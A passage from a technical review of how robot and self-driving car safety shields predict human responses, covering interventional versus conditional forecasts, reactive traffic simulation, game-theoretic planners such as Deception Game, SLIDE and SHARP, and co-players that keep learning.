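Now suppose a self-driving car decides to enter whatever the other car does. Half the time it meets a car that slows early. The other half, it meets one that does not, and 40% of those brake late. So

*P*(gives way | do(enters)) = 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%.

The notation do(*X*), from the theory of causality, means that someone sets *X* instead of merely observing it. Entering does influence the other drivers here, since only 50% slow down on their own. But the conditional probability of 94% overstates the influence, because cautious human drivers mostly enter when they already have a gap.

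The chance that the other car keeps coming is 6% by the conditional figure and 30% by the interventional one. If a third of those cases end in a crash, a shield that uses the conditional figure calculates a risk of 2% when the true risk is 10%. With a limit of 5%, it would let the agent's car enter.

For whole paths, let *x* be the ego path and *y* the other car's path, both divided into time steps. If neither driver knows the other's next move in advance, and the scene history includes everything that both respond to, then

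- *P*(*y* | do(*x*)) = the product over *t* of *P*(*y*ₜ | earlier steps of *x* and *y*)
- *P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y* | do(*x*)) × *W*(*x*, *y*) / *P*(*x*)

Here *W*(*x*, *y*) is the product over *t* of *P*(*x*ₜ | earlier steps of *x* and *y*). It is the probability that a logged driver would follow path *x* around a car behaving like *y*. At the roundabout, *W* is 0.9 if the other car slows early and 0.1 if it doesn't, and *P*(*x*) is 0.5. The probability of early slowing therefore rises from 50% to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 90%. The two probabilities agree if *W* is the same for every *y*, which happens when the logged driver ignored the other car.

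Tang and colleagues demonstrate the error in a simulation of two cars driving towards a crossing point, each 15 metres from it. The human's car travels at 8 metres a second and the robot's at 5, so the robot would normally yield. Instead, the robot accelerates hard to 10 metres a second. Under the conditional distribution, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When they made the robot carry out this plan in 10,000 simulated trials, some humans did not yield, and those who did started braking much later than the conditional distribution implied.

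### Hiding the future part of the plan

According to the formulas, under an intervention the other car's position two seconds from now can depend on what the ego vehicle has done by then, but not on what it will do in the fourth second. This suggests a fix, which Tang and colleagues applied to Trajectron++, an existing prediction network that accepts an ego path. They removed a summary of the whole path that the network received before forecasting the first step. The network still receives the path step by step as it rolls the forecast forward, because that input is harmless.

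To detect such leaks in any network, they divided a six-second ego path into three parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast for the first two seconds. They used the Shapley value, which is the average improvement from adding one input across all combinations of the others. Only the first part can causally affect those two seconds. But in the original network, the two later parts accounted for about 40% of the total improvement in the forecast position at the end of the two seconds. Without the summary, their contribution fell to zero on average.

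Tang and colleagues then compared the networks on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded urban driving. Lower values are better in every column, and the first two columns use the best of six forecasts.

| Network | Average error | Error at the final position | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ego path | 1.73 | 4.02 | 1.86 |
| Whole ego path from the start | 1.61 | 3.76 | 1.61 |
| Ego path step by step only | 1.61 | 3.72 | 1.77 |

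The negative log-likelihood is lower when the network gave a higher probability to what really happened. On that measure, the network with the leak seems much better. It improves on the ordinary forecast by 13%, compared with 5% for the corrected network. A benchmark that scores accuracy on logs therefore gives a better score to the model that is more dangerous to plan with. Tang and colleagues propose that benchmarks first exclude any model in which later parts of the plan affect earlier forecasts. They did not use either network to control a vehicle, so the experiment shows that the leak exists but not how many accidents it would cause.

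Removing the leak is also not enough, because both drivers may be responding to something missing from the model's input. If a light changes and two cars brake side by side, a step-by-step model will forecast from the start of the ego vehicle's braking that its neighbour will soon brake too. The ego vehicle could then brake alone at a green light while its shield relies on a forecast that the next lane will stop. Drivers who wave each other through or make eye contact create the same problem.

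A further difficulty is that a planner can query the network about any path, and the network will return probabilities even if that path appears nowhere in the logs. Tang and colleagues recommend a separate detector for unfamiliar plans. Tolstaya and colleagues similarly suggest checking how likely the ego path is before trusting the forecast. A shield could make worst-case assumptions about unfamiliar plans, but it would then lose the predictor's benefit for unusual manoeuvres.

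Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for larger models in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, separating predicting what follows an action, modelling how responses vary with the action, comparing alternative actions, and identifying a cause. They argue that only the last supports a claim about what an unchosen action would have done, and that it needs explicit assumptions. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) makes the same point about traffic simulators trained on logs, which may learn correlations that no longer hold when someone intervenes. It suggests adding artificial deviations by the ego vehicle to the training data, although someone must then supply the other drivers' responses.

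### Adding a plan to a large traffic model

Large traffic models make it easy to intervene. SMART, for example, forecasts all the vehicles in a scene together, much as a language model writes text. It divides movement into half-second pieces, samples each vehicle's next piece from learned probabilities, and repeats. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look et al., 2026) turns SMART into a conditional predictor without retraining it. After each step, *INTERACT* replaces the piece SMART sampled for the ego vehicle with the corresponding piece of the candidate plan, and the other vehicles respond in the next step.

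They describe this as exact conditioning on the plan. In Tang and colleagues' terms, it is an intervention on the model, because the other vehicles respond only to what the ego vehicle has done so far, and the method gives no extra weight to futures in which a human would have chosen that plan. It therefore avoids the leak. However, SMART learned the vehicles' responses from logs, so hidden causes can still bias its predictions.

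Forecasting the response to every possible plan would take too long. *INTERACT* assumes that other drivers respond to the ego vehicle's intention, such as changing lane early and fast, more than to its exact path. Its planner picks five rough plans, runs SMART once for each to forecast the response, and then improves each plan using its forecast. A penalty keeps the improved plan close to the rough one, because the forecast applies only to similar plans. Without the penalty, the planner made more progress, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by more than six points out of 100, because it found plans that looked safe only under forecasts made for different plans.

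The team tested the planner in nuPlan, a simulator built from real driving logs, which scores each drive out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort. They kept the planner the same and changed only the forecast.

| Forecast | Score on hard everyday scenarios | Score on 30 lane changes in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| SMART, given the plan | 85.35 | 89.07 |
| SMART, not given the plan | 85.49 | 84.71 |
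| Everyone keeps their current velocity | 84.11 | 85.28 |

Using the plan made no real difference in the everyday scenarios, but in the lane changes it raised the score by more than four points, nearly all from progress. None of the three versions caused a collision in the lane changes, so conditioning on the plan made the car faster but not measurably safer. With only 30 scenarios, a few drives could account for much of the gap. The result agrees with the robot-arm simulation of Pandya and colleagues, in which a forecast that used the robot's plan also saved time without reducing collisions.

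Better forecasts do not always lead to better plans. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) took planners that combine forecasting with planning and replaced their forecasts with the other vehicles' true future paths. The planners did no better overall. In one scene, a planner hit a pedestrian when given the true future but avoided the same pedestrian when using its own inaccurate forecast. The team concluded that the planners considered too few good manoeuvres. In a dense lane change, for example, none of the learned planners they examined proposed changing lane.

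*Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) conditions on a deliberately coarse plan of only five points of the ego vehicle's path over five seconds, on the grounds that a planner rarely knows its exact path that far ahead. On recorded highway traffic, adding the ego path to the neighbours' histories cut the average error from 1.55 to 1.39 in one data set and from 1.98 to 1.95 in another, though part of this may come from other changes to the network. The five points came from the path the ego driver actually followed, so the test does not show how the network performs on a plan the driver rejected. The objection of Tang and colleagues also applies in full, since the network receives all five points before it forecasts the first second.

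### Why replayed traffic gives the wrong verdict

A predictor's accuracy on recorded driving does not show whether a shield is safe, so developers test the whole vehicle in simulation. The simplest method is log replay, in which the ego vehicle drives freely while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. Because they cannot react to the ego vehicle, the test can make a shield look safer or less safe than it is.

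A shield can pass a test on replayed logs and still fail in use. When the shield slowed the car on the main road, the waiting driver pulled out 60% of the time, but a replay of the original logs would still show the driver pulling out 5% of the time.

A shield that would succeed with real workers can also fail in log replay. If a new shield lets the robot advance in logged encounters where it had waited, the replayed worker still enters the corridor 90% of the time and collides with the robot, whereas a real worker would enter only 10% of the time.

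A vehicle trained in replay can learn to wait for a gap that the recording guarantees instead of negotiating for one, as Yadav and Meisen (2026) note in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*. They therefore train with simulated drivers who react. They still test with replay, because a poor result among reacting drivers could be due to either the vehicle or the simulated drivers. Replay makes tests repeatable, but the collision reductions they report, up to 79.5% at dense intersections, come from tests in which nobody could respond to the vehicle.

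The usual alternative in nuPlan is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car in front. A car controlled by IDM brakes if the ego vehicle moves into its lane, but will not steer around anyone or give way at a junction out of courtesy. Even in this mode, pedestrians repeat their recorded paths without reacting.

Simulated cars that react badly can be as misleading as cars that don't react. *CaRL* (2025), a study of learned driving, includes a test in which the ego vehicle follows the path the human driver took. The vehicle scored 93.5 among replayed traffic and 80.3 among cars controlled by the IDM formula. Its driving was the same both times, and the human drivers originally around it had coped with that driving, so the 13-point drop reflects the IDM cars' behavior.

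### Rankings that change with the traffic

Simulated drivers that learn from data are the latest substitute. Two benchmarks tested some of the same planners on the same hard scenarios, but with different learned drivers. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose own planner treats the interaction as a game, used SMART. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model, which generates movements by gradually removing noise. The table gives each planner's score. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that tries several speeds along its lane and picks the best, while Diffusion Planner and PlanTF learned by imitating human drivers.

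| Planner | Replay | IDM | SMART drivers | Diffusion drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 65.1 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | 76.0 | 69.2 | 63.1 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF | 69.7 | 61.6 | 57.5 | 73.4 |

The first three columns come from *Driving is a Game* and the last from *nuPlan-R*. Both studies also tested the planners among IDM cars, and the two sets of scores were nearly identical, so other differences in set-up probably don't explain the gap between the last two columns.

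The rule-based planner ranks first with IDM and SMART drivers and last in replay and with diffusion drivers. Peng and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic had made rule-based planners look better than they are, and that their own benchmark is fairer to learned planners. The SMART results conflict with this, since the rule-based planner leads there by 11 points. SMART and diffusion drivers both learned from human driving and both react, yet the choice between them changes which planner ranks first.

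Scores on the *nuPlan-R* benchmark are close to those in replay, possibly because it simulates only the vehicles that interact most with the ego vehicle and replays the rest. An imitation-trained planner would also benefit from traffic that stays near the recordings it learned from.

Results for conditional prediction depend on which simulated drivers are used. DTPP, a planner that forecasts how others will respond to each of its candidate plans, scored 67.9 on lane changes among IDM cars, against 61.6 for PDM-Closed. Among SMART drivers, DTPP scored 45.9 and PDM-Closed 54.1. *INTERACT* also compared forecasts in IDM traffic, so its four-point gain measures how well the planner predicts and exploits the reactions of cars that follow a formula. *Driving is a Game* reports that learned predictors forecast IDM cars poorly because those cars do not drive like people, so the gain among real drivers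 could be larger or smaller.

### How the simulated reactions were checked

If the result depends on the simulated drivers, someone has to show that those drivers react as people do. Researchers have mostly compared simulated drivers with logs of recorded traffic. Peng and colleagues found that the distribution of times to collision in their traffic was about four times closer to the recorded one than in IDM traffic, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. That is good evidence of realism in ordinary driving, but little evidence of how people react when a vehicle behaves unusually, because in the logs a human was driving that vehicle in the usual way.

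Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out another weakness of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a popular contest for traffic models. The model under test controls the ego vehicle along with everyone else, so it can avoid collisions by coordinating both sides. Their benchmark, *ReactSim-Bench*, makes the ego vehicle leave its recorded path by turning elsewhere, shifting sideways or changing speed, in 2,636 scenarios chosen to create a conflict. When the other vehicles replayed their recorded motion, the ego vehicle collided with at least one of them in 83% of scenarios.

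The next table shows how many simulated vehicles per scenario, on average, caused a collision with the ego vehicle. MTR, CTG and VBD are other learned traffic models.

| Simulated traffic | Average distance from the recorded paths | Collisions when the model also drives the ego vehicle | Collisions when the ego vehicle leaves the recorded path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | – | – | 0.98 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.25 | 0.62 |
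| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.01 | 0.14 |

All the models caused far fewer collisions than replay, so they were reacting. But SMART caused about eleven times as many collisions when it no longer controlled the ego vehicle as when it did, even though its vehicles stayed closest to the recordings. MTR strayed furthest from the recordings but nearly matched SMART at avoiding the ego vehicle. Similarity to recordings is therefore a poor guide to how well a model reacts.

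Collision counts do not measure how realistically simulated drivers react. A driver who always brakes for the ego vehicle would score very well, and a shield tested among such drivers would seem safe however aggressive it was. Zhang and colleagues also check that the vehicles stay on the road, drive in the right direction and move in physically possible ways, but none of these checks compares the reaction with a real person's. The counts also vary a great deal with the set-up. In *nuPlan-R*, a diffusion model called Nexus had a 1.75% rate of collisions with the ego vehicle. In *AutoWorld* (2026), which introduces a rival traffic model, the rate was 34.5% with a rule-based planner driving the ego vehicle and 38.3% with a learned one.

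*ReactDrive* (2026) also uses human judges to test its model, which generates video of traffic. The judges saw pairs of videos with the same history and the same ego manoeuvre, without knowing which model had made each one. In 96% of comparisons they preferred the other road users' reactions in the *ReactDrive* video. This measures whether a reaction looks plausible. At the main-road junction, a driver who stays put and a driver who pulls out would both look plausible, but the shield needs an estimate of how often each happens.

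None of these tests uses recordings of real people responding to a manoeuvre chosen independently of their behaviour. Ma and colleagues list controlled and natural experiments among the ways to support such claims. One such experiment would be to have the corridor robot sometimes advance at random, under supervision. Randomising the robot's move makes it independent of the factor *W*, so the conditional and interventional probabilities agree. The experiment cannot cover manoeuvres that are too risky to try, so the shield still has to rely on a model for those.

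## Treating the interaction as a game

Conditional predictors learn people's responses from logs, so they are least reliable for manoeuvres missing from the logs. A designer can instead model what the other driver wants and work out the driver's best response. That response depends on the ego agent's plan, and the ego agent's best plan depends on the response, so this is a problem in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

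### Solving for the plan and the response together

Most planners forecast what each person will do, then search for the best plan while holding that forecast fixed. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) notes that this approach needs little computation but misses how each player's actions influence the other's. This error led the freezing robot's planner to reject routes that people would have opened for it.

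*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) treats the human as a second player. From a starting state *x*, the robot picks a sequence of controls *u*_R for the next few seconds and the human picks a sequence *u*_H. The robot's total reward is *R*_R(*x*, *u*_R, *u*_H) and the human's is *R*_H(*x*, *u*_R, *u*_H). Both rewards depend on both sequences, so the planner needs an assumption about how the two choices are related. Three ideas from game theory each provide such an assumption.

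- A best response is the choice that earns a player the most, given what the other player does.
- In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the other's. This is the usual model of players who choose at the same time.
- In Stackelberg play, one player, the leader, commits first. The follower sees the commitment and makes a best response, and the leader chooses with that response in mind.

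With the robot as leader, the planner solves one problem inside another:

*u*_H\*(*u*_R) = the *u*_H that maximises *R*_H(*x*, *u*_R, *u*_H)

*u*_R\* = the *u*_R that maximises *R*_R(*x*, *u*_R, *u*_H\*(*u*_R))

The first line gives the human's best response to any robot plan. The second gives the robot plan that does best when the human responds this way.

Dragan argues against assuming that people play a Nash equilibrium because computing one is intractable for realistic motion, there are usually several, and people do not make everyday decisions that way. The leader's problem in a leader-follower game is easier because its inner step, finding the follower's best response, is an ordinary planning problem for one person.

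### One merge under three assumptions

Suppose a self-driving car on a slip road can merge ahead of a human driver or wait and merge behind. The driver can slow down or maintain speed. The payoffs below are invented, and the car's is listed first.

| | Driver slows | Driver keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges ahead | 4, 2 | −20, −20 |
| Car waits | 0, 1 | 1, 4 |

The −20 stands for emergency braking and a possible crash. If the car waits and the driver slows anyway, both lose time.

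One planner assumes that the driver ignores the car. Drivers kept their speed in 90% of the logged encounters, and the planner uses that figure for both merging and waiting. Merging is then worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17.6 and waiting is worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the car waits.

A planner that treats the car as the leader works out how the driver would respond to each of the car's options. If the car merges, the driver gets 2 by slowing and −20 by keeping speed, so the driver slows and the car gets 4. If the car waits, the driver keeps speed and the car gets 1, so the planner chooses to merge.

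If the car and the driver choose simultaneously, the game has three Nash equilibria. In one, the car merges and the driver slows. In another, the car waits and the driver keeps speed. Both are equilibria because either player would lose by switching alone. Game theorists call this pattern the game of chicken. In the third equilibrium, both choose at random: the car merges 12% of the time and the driver slows 84% of the time. Merging and waiting are then both worth 0.16 to the car, so the car gains nothing by changing. The car merges while the driver keeps speed in 0.12 × 0.16, or about 2%, of encounters in this third equilibrium.

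The leader's answer depends on the driver responding. Suppose some drivers are distracted and keep their speed whatever the car does, and let *p* be the share who respond. Merging is then worth 4*p* − 20(1 − *p*) and waiting is still worth 1, so merging is better only if *p* is above 87.5%. If one driver in five is distracted, merging is worth −0.8, but a leader model in which every driver responds would still value it at 4.

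### Planners that use their effect on drivers

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that solves the leader's problem. They obtained the human's reward by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that best explains observed behaviour. The car solves the nested problem, takes the first action, observes the driver, and solves it again.

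Sadigh and colleagues found that the car merged behind the driver when its planner treated the driver as a moving obstacle, but merged ahead when the planner anticipated that the driver would brake. The car also blocked two lanes to get a driver to switch to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first, although nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as signals.

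Dragan reports that in a user study with a driving simulator, the car earned significantly more reward than when it treated people as obstacles. This shows that real people often responded as the plan called for. The study measured the car's own reward, so it doesn't show that the encounters were safer.

In the nested formula, the driver responds to parts of the plan that the car has not yet driven, a flaw that Tang and colleagues also found in conditional predictors. Solving the problem again at every step limits the effect, since the driver's real response soon replaces the assumed one. But the car's first move into a gap may already depend on the driver responding to motion the driver cannot yet see.

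A later version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), assumes that drivers usually choose good actions but sometimes err, and it estimates each driver's reward during the encounter. The car can take actions in order to learn. Its reward includes a term for information,

*H*(*b*ₜ) − *H*(*b*ₜ₊₁) + λ · *r*_goal,

where *b*ₜ holds the car's current probabilities for what kind of driver this is, *H* measures how uncertain they are, *r*_goal rewards progress, and λ sets the balance. A car planning this way inches forward at an intersection to see whether the other driver lets it through. This worked significantly better than estimating the driver's type without probing.

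Solving these games fast enough for driving required further simplifications. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) has each autonomous car consider its influence on only one human driver and treat everyone else's actions as fixed. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) combines a coarse game over a long horizon with a detailed plan over a short one. The detailed planner improves the car's path while holding the human's path fixed, then recomputes the human's path, and repeats. If this process settles, each path is a best response to the other among nearby alternatives, which is a local Nash equilibrium. The detailed planner therefore gives up the leader's advantage in exchange for faster computation.

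In an overtaking test, a car with only the short-horizon planner accelerated, then braked and stayed behind the human driver. With the coarse long-horizon game added, it overtook. In one version, it first drove close behind the human driver, then passed if the human moved over and changed lanes itself if not.

Iterative linear-quadratic solvers, which date from 2020, replace the game near the current guess with a simpler one that can be solved exactly. They solve the simpler game, update the guess, and repeat. They can handle several cars at once, but they find only one of the possible equilibria, and the starting guess determines which one.

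Recent work addresses who should lead and combines games with learned models. *From Gambits to Assurances* (Hu, 2025) presents an algorithm that finds the best order of play for a team of robots about 5,000 times faster than brute force, and cuts the time to complete tasks by 35% compared with a solver that ignores order. Hu also describes a planner that keeps a game-based policy close to a pre-trained one by penalising the difference between their probabilities. *DualShield* (2026) uses one worst-case safety calculation both to guide a generative planner towards safe manoeuvres and to shield its choice. In simulated driving it kept a high success rate while staying safe, but it still needs the safety values to be computed in advance.

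### A shield's game against a limited opponent

A worst-case shield already solves a game against an opponent whose only goal is to cause a collision. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes this game against a "virtual" human adversary as the core method for making automation safe around people. The designer limits the adversary's moves in advance, for example by capping an aircraft's thrust.

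The shields described next are less cautious. They still assume a hostile opponent but rule out moves that the robot has reason to think unlikely. They also give the robot a target. The robot wins this reach-avoid game if it reaches the target without entering a failure state.

### *Deception Game*: an opponent who may hide its type

In the roadside example in Hu's 2026 paper, the filter stopped guarding against a Segway rider once the probability of one fell below 0.2. A person could defeat such a filter by walking slowly until it stops guarding against a rider, then speeding up. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes this possibility in the safety calculation.

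Each type of person has a set of possible moves. At any moment, the opponent may use the moves of every type to which the robot's current belief *b* gives a probability of at least ε. The belief changes as the robot observes more, so the game is played over the physical state *x* and the belief together:

*V*(*x*, *b*) = min { *g*(*x*), max { *l*(*x*), max over the robot's moves of min over the human moves allowed by *b* of *V*(next *x*, next *b*) } }

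As before, *g* is the safety margin. The function *l* is zero or more when the robot has reached its target. Unlike in the worst-case equation, the allowed human moves depend on *b*, and the calculation includes future changes in *b*. The calculation never rules out a type for good. If new evidence raises the probability of a Segway rider back above ε, the faster moves are allowed again, and the robot has already planned for that.

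Both players can now gain from influencing the car's belief about the human's type. In one simulated run, the human hid its type for more than four seconds by alternating between pedestrian-like and Segway-like moves. The car then turned left, and to keep threatening it, the human had to move in a direction that only a pedestrian could. This revealed that the human was a pedestrian, the slower type, and the car passed safely in front.

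Hu and colleagues tested a simplified version, small enough to solve almost exactly, in 1,000 simulated crossings. They compared its policy with policies that rely on the most likely type, that ignore currently unlikely types without planning for them to become likely again, or that always guard against every type. In a second set of trials, the human could use moves from types with a probability as low as 0.05, which broke the game's assumption because the policy had been computed with ε = 0.2.

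| Policy | Failures | Average time | Failures when the assumption is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the most likely type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% |
| Ignore unlikely types for now | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% |
| Guard against every type | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% |
| *Deception Game* | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% |

When the car's policy accounted for what it would learn, the car crossed almost as fast as it did under the policy that relied only on its best guess, and it did not fail while the assumption held. The guarantee no longer applied once the assumption was violated.

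The larger version had 18 state variables, too many for an exact solution, so the team trained the policies by reinforcement learning against a simulated adversary. With an ordinary, slightly erratic pedestrian, *Deception Game* failed in 0.5% of runs, compared with 5.2% for the cautious policy, which guards against every type. The cautious policy failed or didn't finish in 54.5% of those runs, compared with 0.7% for *Deception Game*. But when the adversary was free to break the assumption, *Deception Game* failed in 36.4% of runs and the cautious policy in 8.1%. The cautious policy's failures show that a learned approximation of a worst-case shield doesn't guarantee safety in the worst case.

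### SLIDE: an opponent limited by the robot's own plan

The belief in the pedestrian game tracks what kind of person is present, but not how that person will respond to a particular plan. SLIDE, the controller Pandya and colleagues built for the robot arm and human arm reaching for objects on a table, accounts for that response by using a conditional predictor to determine which moves the opponent may make.

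The predictor uses one second of past movement and two seconds of the robot's planned movement to output several possible ways the human arm might move over the next second, each with a probability. For each sufficiently probable one, SLIDE finds the smallest and largest joint torques among the likely torque sequences. The opponent may use any torque within these ranges. The game's state consists of the physical state and the predictor's output, 39 variables in all, and the team solved the game approximately by reinforcement learning.

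SLIDE finished about a quarter faster than a controller that used the same game but whose predictor didn't receive the robot's plan. A simpler influence-unaware shield, which overrides the robot according to a hand-tuned safety score, did much worse, colliding in 19.1% of trials and completing only 52.3% of tasks. Pandya and colleagues blame the hand tuning, which did not always respect the limits of the robot's motors, so this result is weak evidence against such shields in general.

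Most of the benefit seems to have come from ruling out movements the human would not make. The table shows the average range of torque left to the opponent at each of the arm's two joints, out of a possible 20.

| Moments in the test data | Predictor without the plan | Predictor with the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Human changing target | 13.8 and 13.6 | 12.7 and 12.9 |
| All other moments | 11.9 and 12.5 | 6.7 and 7.3 |

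Giving the predictor the robot's plan barely narrowed the predicted range while the human was changing target. In the other 82% of the data, it narrowed the range by more than 40%, probably because the predictor could infer from the robot's destination that the human had no reason to switch.

A naive influence-aware controller assumes that its prediction of the other agent's response is correct. Pandya and colleagues illustrate how this fails with a person who never changes target. The robot reaches for the same object, expecting the person to move away, and collides with them. SLIDE also tries to influence the person, but goes for another object when that fails. The team did not include the naive controller in their 1,000 trials, so they report no collision rate for it.

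They did test SLIDE against humans unlike those in its training data. With stubborn humans who never changed target, it collided in 1.8% of trials and took 2.0 seconds, almost the same as with the humans it was trained on. This suggests that little of its speed came from humans getting out of the way. With humans who always went for whatever the robot seemed to be reaching for, the collision rate doubled from 1.9% to 3.8%. These humans sometimes made moves outside the set the predictor treated as possible, which the stubborn humans did not.

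### Planning so that the shield has less to do

Both of those designs use the guess about the human in the safety calculation. The alternative is to keep a cautious shield and use the guess in the planner, where it can reduce how often the shield has to act.

*SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) uses a worst-case shield that keeps the system inside a safe set of states. The shield overrides the planner with a fallback manoeuvre only if some possible human move could take the next state outside the set. A planner that doesn't account for the shield may choose an efficient path that the shield then interrupts with an emergency manoeuvre. *SHARP*'s planner therefore simulates the shield. Wherever the shield would override the planner, the simulation inserts the fallback manoeuvre and counts it against the path, so the planner avoids paths likely to trigger the shield.

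In simulated driving with human paths from Waymo's recordings, this improved performance by at least 16% on average over a planner that tried to avoid collisions but ignored the shield. Hu and colleagues list as a limitation that their planner assumes the human does not react, although it still beat the baseline in a test with a simulated driver who did react.

*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (Hu, Isele and colleagues, 2023) removes that assumption. Its method is a form of dual control, in which actions serve both to make progress and to gain information. The planner may be uncertain, for example, about how attentive a driver is or which lane the driver prefers. It builds a tree of possible futures and, in the early branches, calculates how its estimates would change after observing the driver's response to its own move. A probing action scores well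 only if the information it gains improves later steps, so the method doesn't need a tuned weight like the λ in the planner that inches forward. The planner also anticipates the shield, as *SHARP* does.

The shield still checks every action. If the car starts in the safe set, it stays there no matter how badly the planner misjudges the driver, as long as the driver's moves stay within the limits the shield assumes.

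In 50 simulated attempts to overtake a driver who might be distracted, the shielded planner had no collisions. Its average cost, which combines deviation from the desired path and control effort, was 19% lower than that of an unshielded version tuned to avoid all collisions. At an intersection with a pedestrian, the cost was 25% lower, again with no collisions.

The team then replayed 50 recorded human paths, with every planner shielded. All runs were safe, and average costs were 1.09 for the full method, 1.35 without awareness of the shield, and 1.86 for an iterative linear-quadratic game solver. Recorded drivers cannot respond to probing, so the test leaves out much of what dual control is for. Hu, Isele and colleagues also say the statistical support is weaker here.

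The planner also ran on model cars a tenth of full size, with a robot as the other car, and computed each plan in less than a tenth of a second. In the runs described in detail, the car without shield awareness wobbled after an emergency override, and the car that didn't probe never overtook. Five runs per planner are enough to show that the method works in real time, but too few to tell much about how often it fails.

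### When the guess about the other player is wrong

A game-based planner can be wrong about what someone wants, and the harm depends on where it uses that belief. In the dual-control planner, a mistaken belief that a driver will yield wastes time, because the shield stops the merge. If the safety calculation relies on the same mistaken belief, it leaves out moves that the driver may make. This is why *Deception Game* failed in more than a third of runs against an adversary that broke its assumption.

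Frequent replanning makes some wrong guesses about what people will do harmless. Dragan describes an online study in which 234 people solved route puzzles with a simulated robot that assumed they would follow the jointly best plan. People did not, but the team finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed the plan after each of the person's moves than when it stuck to the original. Nothing in a puzzle is irreversible, but a car that has moved into a gap may not have time to act on what it learns.

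Having several equilibria causes trouble even when everyone's goals are known. In the merging game, suppose the car computes "car merges, driver slows" and the driver has in mind "car waits, driver keeps speed". The car then merges while the driver keeps speed, and both get −20. One remedy is to watch the driver, infer which equilibrium the driver is playing, and switch to it. The linear-quadratic solver in the dual-control tests did this. In one run it stayed stuck behind a driver who was willing to make room, because the car never did anything that would have revealed that willingness. Watching helps only if the other player's behaviour differs between the equilibria early enough for the car to respond.

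Leader models remove the ambiguity by assuming who leads. If the car and the driver both expect to lead, the car merges, the driver keeps speed, and both get −20 again. If each expects the other to lead, the car waits and the driver slows, for payoffs of 0 and 1. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* proposes a planner that can change roles as evidence comes in. An algorithm that computes the best order of play is useful for robots that can all be told the result, but a stranger in the next lane has not agreed to that order.

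The computation these games require pushes designers towards weaker guarantees. Grid methods that solve a safety game almost exactly have traditionally handled only about five continuous variables, and including a belief or a second person adds more. Hu and colleagues extended *Deception Game* to 200 variables by training a neural network, but acknowledge that this gives up the theoretical guarantee. They also tested that version mainly on one intersection.

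For these reasons, designers keep the worst-case shield available as a fallback. Pandya and colleagues suggest switching from SLIDE to the worst-case controller when the predictor's recent forecasts have been poor. But the switch may come too late, because SLIDE allows the robot into states that are safe only if the human's moves stay within the predicted limits. If the robot is already in such a state when the forecasts turn out to be wrong, the worst-case controller may have no safe action left.

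The fallback is certain to work only if the robot stays within the states that are safe against every possible move. This restriction can slow the robot, as in the small *Deception Game* test, where guarding against every type made the crossing a third slower.

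## Co-players that are learning too

Planners that treat an interaction as a game predict a driver's response from the driver's goals, assuming that the way the driver chooses stays the same. Some co-players change how they choose as they learn. Suppose the robot shares its corridor with another company's forklift, whose software updates its policy after every shift to earn more reward. A response that the robot's designers measured last month may be out of date today.

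### How an update makes a correct model wrong

When the co-player's policy is fixed, the shield's transition probabilities are an average of the physics *T* over the co-player's actions. If the co-player is learning, the same formula needs a subscript *k* for the number of updates so far:

*P*ₖ(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = Σ πₖ(*b* | *s*) · *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*), summed over the co-player's actions *b*.

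*T* stays the same, but an update that changes πₖ generally changes *P*ₖ too. The environment one learner faces therefore keeps changing as other agents change, which is called nonstationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected reward can then change even if its own policy and the rules of the environment stay the same. The standard proofs that a single learner will converge assume one fixed *P*, so they no longer apply.

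Small updates matter because a shield estimates risk over several steps. If an update shifts the co-player's action probabilities by at most *d* in every state, the chance of an accident within *h* steps can change by as much as *h* × *d*. For a ten-step shield, a shift of two percentage points can change that risk by up to 20 percentage points.

In this example with invented payoffs, the robot and the forklift can each enter the corridor or wait. Waiting earns 0, and entering earns 1 if the other vehicle waits and −4 if both enter. If the robot enters with probability *x*, the forklift earns (1 − *x*) − 4*x* = 1 − 5*x* on average by entering. The robot is cautious and enters 10% of the time, so the forklift gains 0.5 by entering. If each update raises the forklift's probability of entering, *y*, by a tenth of that gain, six updates take *y* from 10% to 40%.

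The robot's shield blocks any action with a risk above 10%. When both vehicles go in, they collide half the time. The designer fitted the model when *y* was 10%, so the shield calculates a 5% risk for going in and allows it. After the six updates the true risk is 20%, but the shield still allows it.

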